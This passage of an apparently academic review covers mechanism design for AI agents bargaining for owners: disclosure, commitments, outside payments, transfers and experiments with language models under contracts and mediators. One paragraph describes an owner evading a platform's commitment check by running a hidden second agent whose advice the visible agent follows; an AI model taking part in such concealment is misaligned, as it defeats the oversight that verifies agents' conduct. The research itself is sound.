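Simple verifiable disclosure is sometimes enough. Owners with the most favorable information reveal it, which makes silence look bad for the rest, so the best of these reveal theirs too, and so on until nearly everyone has. But disclosure can expose more than the fact at issue. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from research on war, one country could avoid a war by letting the other's inspectors see how strong its army is. The inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other country could attack. So it refuses, and war follows if its army is strong but the other country thinks that unlikely enough. With conditional disclosure, it would admit the inspectors only after the other country had bound itself not to exploit what they found. A firm that could prove its costs only by opening its books, including its customer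 list, would face a similar problem.

The technical requirements are demanding. Each agent has to show that the code it shares is what governs its behavior. Sharing code can also reveal information that the agent wants to release only under certain conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private data in separate modules, or putting copies of the agents in a secure box. The copies could inspect each other fully but report only what the agreed rules allow, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. Cryptographic methods for computing on hidden data might serve the same purpose.

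DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version of Oesterheld's program that discloses as well as cooperates, so the agents need not be identical. This version is an approximate equilibrium. If each program cooperates unconditionally with probability 1 percent, an owner who deviates can gain at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game. When they published this work, they thought that neither AI systems nor human institutions were transparent enough, and how to build such programs into machine-learning systems was an open question.

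A perfectly transparent agent can prove only what it knows. In the example, an owner who values an object at 0.5 could tell its agent 0.4, and the agent would honestly disclose the wrong number, lowering the price from 0.4 to 0.35. The owner has a good reason to deceive its agent only if the agent has to reveal what it is told. The proof therefore needs a source that the owner does not control, such as audited accounts or a supplier's signed invoice. Such records exist for many costs, but rarely for how much a buyer wants something. Where they are missing, the impossibility theorem still applies to the owners.

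### Bad equilibria and disputes over the gain

Most of these theorems show that a good equilibrium exists, not that agents will play it. Tewolde and colleagues point out that in their dilemmas, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject every contract, because one vote in favor changes nothing if all the others vote no. Geffner and colleagues argue that a bad equilibrium of their procedure cannot be much worse than the original game, since any player can end the procedure after one small round, and that people tend to avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone. This makes the procedure fairly safe to try, but it does not guarantee an improvement. Agents have a stronger reason to accept a mediator whose offer is never worse than staying out.

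Choosing among good equilibria can be harder, because the owners want different ones. With staged promises, the tool ban can give the owners any split of 8.47 that leaves each with more than 3.90. If both commit in advance to accept no less than 4.40, they need 8.80 in total, so the ban fails even though each knows exactly what it is worth to the other. The ability to commit makes such deadlocks more likely, because an owner that commits first can leave the other to choose between a poor deal and none. Geffner and colleagues propose a default for cases without an explicit agreement, such as dividing the gain equally. Here, owner 1 would pay 0.385 and each owner would end up with about 4.24. Such a default works only if nobody can commit to rejecting it.

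Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, assume that owners may never agree on which equilibrium to play. In their example, two countries leave a dispute to representatives, and war remains possible however clever everyone is. They look for joint instructions that leave both countries at least as well off as the original game would have, however the representatives would have played it. A failed negotiation might then end in something less destructive than war, but the instructions don't settle who gets the larger share.

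The folk theorems also test voluntariness by comparing an owner's payoff with its security level, which is the most it can guarantee itself when the others do their worst. This is a weaker test than comparing the payoff with what the owner would get without a scheme. In the ten-owner model, an owner gets 9.5 if everyone acts separately, but only 0.5 if the other nine make no effort. Suppose the nine bind themselves to make an effort of 1 each if the tenth makes an effort of 5, and no effort otherwise. The tenth then gets 1.5 by agreeing and 0.5 by refusing, so it agrees and ends up 8 worse off than before anyone could commit. Each of the nine rises from 9.5 to 13.5. This outcome passes the theorems' test. A rule against threats that leave an outsider worse off than it would be without any scheme would exclude it, but somebody would have to enforce that rule too.

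### What somebody has to enforce

Every scheme here depends on outside enforcement. Jackson and Wilkie assume that promises are legally enforceable and that a court can observe what each player did. They set no limit on how much a player can promise, but a promise to pay 20 in a game worth 3 is credible only if the owner has 20 to pay. An escrow deposit would make such a promise credible, but it would tie up the money. It would also exclude small firms or leave them exposed to rivals with enough money to make larger threats.

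A commitment also covers only conduct that someone can check. A platform hosting the negotiation can detect whether owner 2's agent calls the market-price tool, but it may not detect a second agent on owner 2's own computers that consults the tool and passes on its advice. Publishing the first agent's code would not reveal this, since that agent could follow its code exactly and treat the advice as an ordinary instruction from its owner.

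## What is proved about steering agents with outside payments

Promises among owners can backfire because whoever makes a promise has a stake in the outcome. An outsider without a stake may do better. Suppose a platform has money and a reputation for paying what it owes. It can offer to pay owners for certain choices, but it cannot ban a tool, fine anyone or change the rules.

### Promises that cost nothing

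Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in which two owners each choose a format for their agents' negotiation, either free-form language or structured messages. Owner 1 has a powerful language model and prefers free-form language, while owner 2 prefers structured messages. If the formats differ, the agents misunderstand each other and both owners lose.

| | Owner 2: language | Owner 2: structure |
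|---|---|---|
| Owner 1: language | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| Owner 1: structure | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, each with a total of 8. In a third equilibrium, both owners choose at random and often mismatch, so the expected total is 1.83.

The platform now promises a bonus of 8 to an owner who chooses language when the other chooses structure. That owner would get 6 instead of −2, which is more than it would get from structure. Language was already the better choice when the other owner also chose it, so it is now dominant for both. Both owners therefore choose language, and the platform pays nothing because the condition for the bonus is never met.

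The method comes from work that first appeared in 2003. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, calculate what an outsider must actually pay to make any chosen combination of actions dominant:

*cost = the sum, over all owners, of the most each could gain by deviating alone from the target*

When everyone else follows the target, the payer only has to match what an owner could gain by deviating. It may have to promise much more for cases in which others deviate, but those cases don't arise once following the target is a dominant strategy for everyone. The cost is zero if the target is an equilibrium, since nobody then gains by deviating alone, and positive otherwise.

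Steering agents with outside payments can cost as much as the owners gain from cooperating. In the shared project where each contribution costs 5, an owner gains 2 by holding back while the other contributes, so the outsider must pay 4 in total, which equals the two owners' gain from cooperating. In the model with ten owners who choose an effort, full cooperation costs 405, also the entire gain. The tool ban would cost only 0.05. If the payer asks the owners to cover the cost, each may prefer to let the others pay.

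### What can go wrong with a free promise

The platform must be able to pay the 8 even though it doesn't expect to. If each agent picks the wrong format by mistake 1 percent of the time, the platform pays about 0.16 per negotiation on average.

Owners might also trigger a payment on purpose. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two owners each choose between a fast and a slow server. An owner gets 6 from the fast server or 4 from the slow one if it has the server to itself, and half as much if they share. To keep them apart, the payer promises 10 to owner 1 if both choose the fast server, and 10 to owner 2 if both choose the slow one. Owner 1 then chooses the fast server and owner 2 the slow one, and they get 10 between them. If they agreed to both choose the fast server instead, they would get 16 between them, 6 from the server and 10 from the payer.

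But if both chose the fast server, they would get 16 in total, including the promised 10. Owner 1 could pay owner 2 to join it there, and both would come out ahead at the payer's expense. Promises of just over 1 to owner 1 and just over 4 to owner 2 would steer them equally well without making such a deal profitable. A payer should therefore promise no more than necessary, especially when the owners can make binding deals with each other.

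The payer must also observe what the owners do. If the target requires them to choose at random, the payer must either inspect the program that makes the random choice, or make the choice itself and recommend an action to each owner. Private information is a greater obstacle, because the payer sees an owner's action but not the owner's values. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that free implementation is then impossible in general, although it works for some equilibria of VCG auctions.

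A voluntary promise can still leave an owner worse off. If both owners had been using the structured format, the move to language would lower owner 2's payoff from 5 to 3. Owner 2 cannot prevent this by turning down its own bonus, because the promise to owner 1 alone makes language dominant for owner 1, and owner 2 then does best to use language too. As a fairer alternative, Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that the platform toss a coin to choose one format and recommend it to both owners. Each would then get 4 on average, which is still 1 less than owner 2 gets when both use the structured format.

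### Paying agents that learn

Many agents learn by trying actions and repeating those that earned high payoffs, rather than working out in advance what a promise implies. Theorists often assume that such agents have *no regret*, which means that an agent's average payoff is at least what the best single action would have earned, minus a gap that shrinks toward zero over many rounds. No-regret agents can still settle on a bad equilibrium.

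In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026, first version 2023) asked how much a mediator must spend to move no-regret learners to a better equilibrium. They found that no fixed total budget can guarantee success, but that a slowly growing total is enough, even if the average payment per round falls to zero.

To see why a fixed budget fails, suppose two agents have settled on the worse of two equilibria. Neither has any regret, because each is doing the best it can given what the other does. The mediator promised payments for exactly this situation, so a promise that costs nothing at the target may cost money here. The proof constructs agents that collect the money whenever the offers are large enough to upset the bad equilibrium, and otherwise return to it. In the proof's example, each disruption costs the mediator more than 0.5, so a budget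 of 100 pays for fewer than 200 of them. After that, the agents stay in the bad equilibrium forever, and their average regret still falls to zero. Many real learners might leave the bad equilibrium after a short subsidy, but the no-regret assumption doesn't guarantee it.

The successful scheme assumes that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The mediator pays an owner a small bonus *α* whenever its agent takes its target action, plus 1 if any other agent is off target. The target action is then better than any alternative by at least *α*, whatever the others do. Each round off target therefore adds at least *α* to an agent's regret. If its total regret after *T* rounds is at most *√T*, it is off target in at most *√T/α* rounds.

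A larger bonus gets agents to the target faster but costs more. The best compromise is to set *α* at about *T<sup>−1/4</sup>*. For two agents, this gives the following upper limits:

| Rounds | Bonus | Share of rounds off target | Average payment per owner | Total payment per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02 | 2,000,000 |

The limit on the average payment falls to a tenth of its earlier value, but the limit on the total rises a thousandfold, so "vanishing" payments can still add up to a large total.

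The basic scheme requires the mediator to know the owners' payoffs and an upper bound on the agents' regret. Steering is harder in interactions with several stages if the mediator sees only the moves the agents actually make. The mediator may then have to reward choices in situations that rarely occur. Zhang, Farina and colleagues proved that steering can fail in this case under any fixed cap on the payment per round, so their solution lets the cap grow with the number of rounds.

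### What later work has changed

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the mediator no longer needs to know the agents' payoffs in advance, because it can learn them through payments. The mediator repeatedly lowers the payment for whichever action the agent chooses and raises the payments for the others. If the payments settle at an average of 0.7 for one action and 1.3 for another, the agent must value the first action 0.6 more. Halving the error in this estimate takes about four times as many rounds, and the mediator pays throughout.

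Zhang, Chen and colleagues also drop the requirement that payments fade away, since a mediator may gain enough from an outcome to pay for it forever. They calculate the best long-run result, net of payments, that the mediator can guarantee.

Permanent payments may be unavoidable if the target isn't an equilibrium. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two investors who don't know whether conditions are good or bad. It shows that vanishing payments can fail to steer them to the mediator's chosen target, even if the mediator also gives them information about the conditions. This fits Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, because an owner that can gain by deviating has to be compensated in every round.

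The 2023 work left open whether a mediator that sees only the agents' actual moves could find the best equilibrium and steer them to it at the same time. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, November 2026) showed that it can, even without knowing the payoffs. The average payment again falls to zero, but at a rate of about *T<sup>−1/8</sup>*, so halving it can take 256 times as many rounds. The method also tests every combination of complete plans the agents might follow, which is impractical in large games. It assumes that agents learn separately for each label the mediator attaches to a round, so that what they learn in one test does not affect the next.

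These results are consistent with the theorems on private information, because a no-regret agent responds to the payments it is offered without considering how the mediator will use what its choices reveal. An owner who expects the mediator to use those choices against them could instruct the agent to hold out for more money, and the mediator would then learn the wrong values. Yorulmaz and Başar's mediator also aims for the equilibrium that is best for the mediator, which may leave some owners worse off than before.

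### Transfers that balance

Steering agents doesn't always require outside money. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) adapts Monderer and Tennenholtz's promised payments to owners who pay each other. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, October 2026), a regulator instead taxes some owners and subsidizes others. The transfers must always sum to zero, and every owner must end up at least as well off as at the original equilibrium.

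Each owner chooses a number, such as a price or a quantity. The regulator knows all the payoff functions and proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates each owner's payoff at the original equilibrium, and their total.
2. It considers every combination of actions with at least that total, and picks the one that scores highest on its own measure of social welfare.
3. It compensates every owner that would lose, and divides any remaining gain in fixed shares.
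4. It adds charges and subsidies that depend on the owners' actions, so that nobody gains by leaving the target.

The condition on the total in step 2 ensures there is enough money to compensate everyone. Yan and colleagues prove that with three or more owners, this condition is enough for suitable transfers to exist. With two owners, the regulator has less freedom because whatever one pays, the other receives. The target must then also be a point where a small change in at least one owner's action would leave the total unchanged. The combination of actions with the highest total always qualifies.

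In their two-owner example, the payoffs before transfers are:

*owner 1: −(x₁ − 4)² − x₂² + 2x₁x₂*

*owner 2: −(x₂ − 4)² − 2x₁x₂*

At the original equilibrium, *x₁* is 4 and *x₂* is 0. Owner 1 gets 0 and owner 2 gets −16. The total is highest, at −8, when *x₁* is 4 and *x₂* is 2, but then owner 1 gets 12 and owner 2 gets −20.

Direct calculation shows that the regulator can fix this by making owner 1 pay owner 2 *4(x₁ + x₂ − 4)*. Near the target, each extra unit of *x₂* benefits owner 1 by about 4 and each extra unit of *x₁* harms owner 2 by about 4, so owner 1 pays for both effects. At the target, owner 1 pays 8, which leaves owner 1 with 4 and owner 2 with −12. Each has gained 4, and neither can do better by changing only its own action.

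#### When agents find the target

The agents don't have to calculate the new equilibrium. Each keeps adjusting its action in whatever direction currently raises its payoff, and the regulator doesn't need to know how fast. For three or more owners, Yan and colleagues prove that the agents reach the target from any starting point if:

- payoffs are smooth, and each owner has diminishing returns to its own action;
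- the owners' total payoff and the regulator's welfare measure are strictly concave, so each has a single peak;
- some weighted sum of the owners' payoffs after transfers is concave, which ensures that no other outcome would be better for one owner without hurting another;
- an agent's own diminishing returns outweigh its reactions to the others, after suitable rescaling, so that the adjustments die down.

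If the original game fails either of the last two conditions, the regulator can add terms to the transfers that make large departures from the target more costly. Such terms exist as long as the payoff functions do not curve too sharply.

Every owner is guaranteed to do at least as well in the final equilibrium as in the original one, but may do worse along the way. An owner may also gain more by staying out while the others cooperate, as in the ten-owner model, so the regulator still needs the power to tax owners that would rather leave.

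#### How priority can leave nobody better off

A regulator may want to favor one owner, so Yan and colleagues let it give the owners' payoffs different weights. In the two-owner example, a higher weight on owner 2 has the following effect:

| Weight on owner 2 | Target (*x₁*, *x₂*) | Gain to divide |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4, 2 | 8 |
| 60% | 3, 2 | 7 |
| 67% | 2, 2 | 4 |
| 71% or more | 1.17, 2 | 0 |

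In the last row, owner 2's payoff before transfers rises from −16 to −8.69, but owner 1's falls from 0 to −7.31. Owner 2 has to compensate owner 1 for that loss, which uses up its entire gain. Both owners end with the payoffs they started with, including the owner the regulator wanted to help. Yan and colleagues call this the agent priority paradox and find the same effect in a game with three firms that share research.

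The paradox arises because the weights apply to payoffs before transfers. If the regulator chose the highest total and then gave owner 2 the whole gain, owner 2 would end with −8 and owner 1 would still have 0. A regulator that wants to help a particular owner should therefore give that owner a larger share of the gain. Weights make more sense if the regulator cares about the actions themselves, such as how much each firm produces.

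"Nobody worse off" also covers only those whose payoffs the regulator counts. In another example from Yan and colleagues, four competing sellers raise their prices by between 8 and 30 percent, so customers pay more, and after transfers each seller has the same profit as before.

### Vouchers for choosing a model

Madmon and Tennenholtz apply restrictions and payments to their game based on 13 language models that bargain with one another. Without any scheme, owner 1, whose agent makes the first offer, gets about 0.047, and owner 2 gets 0.026.

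| Scheme | Owners' total, excluding vouchers | Increase | Cost of vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | | 0 |
| Restricted list of models | 0.082 | 11% | 0 |
| Recommendations with vouchers | 0.095 | 30% | 0.007 |

The restricted list of Gemini models leaves out the older model that adds a worse equilibrium. The platform could instead keep that model and select the better equilibrium with a promise of payment that costs it nothing.

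Under the voucher scheme, all 13 models stay available. The platform draws a pair of models at random, with probabilities chosen in advance, and recommends one to each owner. It pays vouchers, such as computing credits, for certain pairs if both owners comply. The vouchers cost 10 percent of the original total, and about 94 percent of that goes to owner 1.

#### Would the owners accept?

Madmon and Tennenholtz choose the probabilities and vouchers to maximize the owners' total minus the cost of the vouchers. They require that no owner gain by ignoring its recommendation while the other follows. This is weaker than individual rationality, because following the recommendation may be an owner's best response to the other's new model but still leave it worse off than before the scheme. The calculation does not ensure that owner 1 gets at least 0.047 and owner 2 at least 0.026, and neither does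 the restricted list. For both schemes, Madmon and Tennenholtz report the change in the total but not each owner's share. The increases of 11 and 30 percent therefore depend on both owners accepting the schemes, and the results do not establish whether they would.

The restricted list raises the total by about 0.008, so at most one owner can lose, and the other gains enough to compensate it. Without compensation, an owner that loses would prefer a platform without the list. The voucher scheme raises the total by 0.022 before counting the vouchers, which leaves more room for agreement. With a suitable fixed payment between them, both owners would be better off.

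The platform could instead add the two missing requirements to its calculation. A solution would always exist, since the platform can recommend the models the owners already use and pay nothing. But the best solution might achieve less than the 30 percent.

#### Who could pay?

The restricted list needs no funding, though the developers of the excluded models lose customers. The vouchers cost about a third of what they add to the total. A platform that earns a 10 percent commission on the owners' payoffs would recover only 0.002 of the 0.007 it spends on vouchers. It would need a commission of about 34 percent to break even.

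The owners could pay for the vouchers themselves through a joining fee. They would get the same amount back as vouchers and keep the whole gain of 0.022 between them. The fee must not depend on which models they choose, or it would weaken the incentive the vouchers create. Both owners would also have to commit before seeing their recommendations, because an owner with an unfavorable recommendation might otherwise withdraw. If they don't know each other's payoffs, each has a reason to understate its gain so that the other pays more of the fee.

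A model developer might offer to fund the vouchers if the platform recommends its models. The platform would then have a reason to favor those models even when another pair would give the owners a higher total.

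## Experiments in which participants may accept or refuse a scheme

The theorems show which agreements could last, but participants still have to find them and choose to join. Experimenters have studied this choice in people, simple learning programs and language models. In all three, the results depend heavily on what happens when someone refuses.

### People who stay out

Saijo and Yamato's theory predicts that some people will stay out of a shared project and let others pay for it. Cason, Saijo and Yamato (2002), in *Voluntary Participation and Spite in Public Good Provision Experiments*, tested this with pairs of participants in the United States and Japan. Each person first decided whether to take part in funding a project that would benefit both, then learned the other's decision before choosing how much to contribute. Nobody had the same partner in more than one period, so there was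 no point in training a partner to behave better.

The theory predicted a stable mixture of joining and staying out, in which both choices yield the same average payoff. Only the American results fit this prediction. The Japanese participants acted more spitefully in the early periods, giving up some of their own payoff to lower the other person's. Yet Cason and colleagues found that this spite eventually led the Japanese participants to contribute more efficiently than the Americans.

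Saijo and Yamato's two-owner example shows how spite can encourage participation. Owner 1 gets 4.22 by joining and 5.20 by staying out, because owner 2 will still build 3 units alone. But if owner 2 responds by building only 1.8 units, owner 1 gets 4.18, which is less than it would have got by joining. Building less lowers owner 2's own payoff by only 0.33. In a follow-up, *Non-excludable Public Goods Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and colleagues let participants commit in advance to contributing nothing. Fewer participants did so as the periods went by, which the researchers again attributed to spite rather than kindness.

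In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl let participants set up an organization that would punish its members for contributing too little to a public good. In theory, some players should be willing to form such an organization even if others stay out and benefit for free. Organizations formed often and raised contributions, but participants were unwilling to set one up when others could benefit without joining.

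This matters for the unanimity clause among ten owners, which was weak because nine signatories do better to go ahead without the tenth than to let the agreement lapse. People who would rather lose money than be exploited will let it lapse anyway, which makes the threat to do so believable. An agent that only maximizes its owner's payoff will not do this in a one-time encounter, so the rules of the scheme have to make the threat believable.

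### Programs that learn whether to join

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers built such rules for agents trained by reinforcement learning. These agents start knowing nothing about a game and gradually learn to repeat actions that earned them rewards.

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) compared two mediators in Cleanup, a simulated world where two agents earn rewards by eating apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a river. At the start of each episode, each agent could let a mediator make all its later moves. If both did, either mediator played a cooperative strategy for them. If only one did, the "punishing" mediator used that agent to harm the other, while the "Pareto" mediator let both play as they would have without it.

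The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time but never learned to delegate to the punishing one. While they were still experimenting, an agent that delegated usually did so alone, and the resulting punishment left both agents with low payoffs. A threat that would support full cooperation in equilibrium can keep agents from reaching that equilibrium.

McAleer and colleagues also tested the value of being able to refuse the mediator. In a simulated booking system with 300 restaurants, the mediator had only partial data on how much each diner liked each restaurant. When the missing data mattered most, the voluntary mediator produced more total value than a planner that assigned every diner a table from the same partial data. Diners could keep their own choice when the mediator's estimate of their preferences was wrong, whereas the planner often assigned them to restaurants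 they disliked.

In larger groups, agents can gain by refusing a mediator that never reacts to refusals. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a game in which each agent may contribute one unit to a pool, which the game then multiplies and divides equally among all. Suppose there are three agents and the pool doubles. If a mediator contributes for any two agents that join, the third gains 4/3 by staying out and only 1 by joining. Their solution was a mediator that contributes only 75 percent of the time when one agent is missing, so that the third agent gains 1 either way.

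The mediator learned its strategy alongside the agents. A simple version maximized the total payoff of the agents that had joined. An adjusted version also had to make joining at least as good as staying out.

| Agents | Simple mediator: joined | Simple mediator: gain achieved | Adjusted mediator: joined | Adjusted mediator: gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| 10 | 16% | 0.5% | 96% | 83% |
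| 25 | 12% | 1.4% | 93% | 82% |

With three agents, the adjusted mediator settled on contributing 77 percent of the time when one agent stayed out, close to the calculated 75 percent. Like the Japanese participants, it held back contributions when someone stayed out, but it did so by design rather than out of spite, and only as much as necessary.

Longer commitments also improved the results. In a three-agent version with many steps, the adjusted mediator achieved 48 percent of the possible gain when agents could leave after every step, and 99 percent when they had to stay for ten steps. With ten-step commitments, even the simple mediator achieved 96 percent.

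Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied contracts in which one agent proposed payments that depended on what everyone did, and any other agent could veto the proposal. In prisoner's dilemmas with two, four and eight agents, contracts led to full cooperation, while agents that could only give each other gifts kept defecting. In more complex games such as Cleanup with four or eight agents, ordinary training failed because agents had to judge contracts before they knew how the game would go under them. Christoffersen and colleagues solved this by first having the agents play under randomly chosen contracts.

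In one of their games, as with the tool ban, the best outcome hurts someone. Cars approaching a merge hold up an ambulance, which loses 100 points for every step of delay, while a car loses only 1. Slowing down leaves the cars worse off, so they will agree to it only for a payment. The ambulance and the cars did much better in total with contracts than without.

The researchers set the form of these contracts in advance, and the proposer chose a single number, such as the payment for each piece of waste removed from the river. In theory, the proposer offers the others just enough to make them accept and keeps the rest of the gain. Letting several agents make proposals does not reliably solve this problem, because some equilibria then become inefficient.

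### Language models that propose, vote and sign

A language model can read the rules of a scheme instead of learning them by trial and error, so researchers can test the same agent under many schemes. Tewolde and colleagues did this in CoopEval with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They instructed each model to maximize its own points, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of all the models tested.

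They played four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep one unit or contribute it. The game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the lower seller gets its price plus 2, and the other gets that same price minus 2.
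- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money, while the other decides whether to share the returns.

In two of the schemes, repetition and reputation, players have nothing to accept or refuse. These schemes serve mainly as a comparison. Under repetition, the same players have an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round and can see what happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, players meet a new partner each round and see that partner's record. In one version, they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.

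Mediators and contracts, by contrast, need the agents' consent:

1. Each agent proposes a mediator or a contract. A mediator's rule states which action it will take for those who delegate, depending on how many do. A contract sets a payment for each action.
2. Each agent approves as many of the proposals as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and chance decides ties.
3. Each agent decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if all sign. With a mediator, there is no such step.
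4. The agents play the game. If there is a mediator, each may delegate to it or act for itself.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates.

| Scheme | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
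| Reputation, longer records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a scheme, all models except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the longer-record form of reputation, so they were surprised that the results differed so much. Under reputation, models that saw longer records cooperated less than models that saw only their partner's record.

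The last column comes from a simulation of what happens when owners switch to better-performing models. All six models start with equal shares of the population. Over 1,000 steps, models with above-average payoffs gain share and the others lose it. Without a scheme, this process removes the last cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removes the models that fail to cooperate when cooperating would raise their payoff. The simulation assumes that each model keeps behaving as it did in the original matches, so it can't show whether newer models would find ways to exploit the schemes.

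#### Did every model gain?

A high average could hide losses for some participants, which would matter if they were free to leave. The payoffs for individual models suggest that such losses were rare. In 47 of the 48 combinations of a model, a game and either mediation or contracts, the model earned more on average than it did in the same game without a scheme.

The exception is Claude in the public goods game with contracts. It earned 0.85 on average, compared with 1.04 without a scheme, while Qwen earned 1.78. The uncertainty is large, about 0.62 either way, so a few bad contracts may account for the result. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs, so Claude had agreed to every contract under which it lost. An agent's signature is therefore weak evidence that a contract benefits the agent's owner.

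Many of the gains also went to models that did little to earn them. The Gemini model without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

#### What the models proposed and approved

In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. The exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. Once a contract won the vote, all players signed it even more often.

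Not every proposal was sound. If a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma also cooperates for a player who delegates alone, the other player can defect and get 3 instead of 2. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 percent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games, mainly because of weak proposals from GPT-4o, Qwen and GPT-5.2.

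Contracts did best in the public goods game, where 94 percent of proposals made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did. In the trust game, only 50 to 67 percent of most models' proposals did this, although Claude's reached 83 percent. This may be partly because the trust game requires a larger payment. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting, so a payment of 1 is enough to remove the temptation. In the trust game, a player gains 10 by keeping all the returns, so a payment of 1 is far too small.

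Voting made up for many of these mistakes, because a group needs only one good proposal and enough agents that can recognize it. In effect, better models designed the scheme for weaker ones.

#### Why weaker models did not delegate

Even with a good mediator available, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to use it. With mediation, GPT-4o averaged 0.24 and Qwen 0.58, while the other four models scored between 0.76 and 0.87. In some cases, GPT-4o correctly worked out that delegating was its best choice, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Choosing at random makes sense in a game like rock-paper-scissors, but here it lost GPT-4o the benefit of the mediator.

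Contracts leave an agent with an easier final decision than mediators do. Once everyone has signed, a good contract has changed the payoffs so that cooperating earns more. With a mediator, an agent has to consider what the mediator will do for each possible number of delegators. Tewolde and colleagues think this explains why contracts did better in the mixed population but not after selection had removed the weaker models.

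The difference was largest in the public goods game, where mediation scored 0.47 and contracts 0.88. To deter free riding, a mediator has to withhold contributions unless all three players delegate, so a single mistake can ruin the outcome for everyone. If each seat is equally likely to go to any of the six models, at least one of GPT-4o and Qwen plays in 56 percent of two-player games and 70 percent of three-player games.

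However, contracts helped less than mediation or reputation when Tewolde and colleagues ran a stag hunt. In this game, cooperating is already the best reply to a player who cooperates, so the players only need to coordinate. Full cooperation pays 5. The average payoff was 3.67 without a scheme, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation and at least 4.89 with reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen gained almost nothing from contracts. When agents only need to agree on which equilibrium to play, adding payments may give them more ways to go wrong.

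The models' written reasoning suggests why the stronger ones accepted the schemes. GPT-5.2, itself one of the six models, classified most of these explanations as based at least partly on the agent's own payoff or on equilibrium play. Such explanations may not reveal what produced a decision, but they fit the payoffs. Self-interested models defected when nothing stopped them and cooperated when a scheme made cooperation more profitable.

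### Choosing a group with sanctions

Agents can also consent to a scheme by moving to a group that uses it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with language models, following a 2006 experiment with people by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach.

Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it among the group's members. In one of the groups, members could then spend one token to reward another member with one token or punish them by taking away three. An agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

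| Participants | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 93% in the final rounds | 18.3 | not given |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70% | 12.6 | 37.0 |
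| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 43% | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 39.8 |

People had at first preferred the group without sanctions and then moved to the group with them. Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-4o also chose sanctions almost unanimously. People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, whereas every model mostly gave rewards. In this game, a reward transfers tokens from one member to another without changing the total, while a punishment destroys four tokens, three from the target and one from the punisher.

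This explains the poor result for o3-mini with high reasoning. Its average contribution would have produced a payoff of about 47.5 if nobody had punished anyone. The agents earned 37.0, less than if they had all contributed nothing. Punishments destroyed about 10.6 tokens per agent in each round, even though no agent had to join the group that allowed them. This result comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview, so it shows only that voluntary sanctions can backfire.

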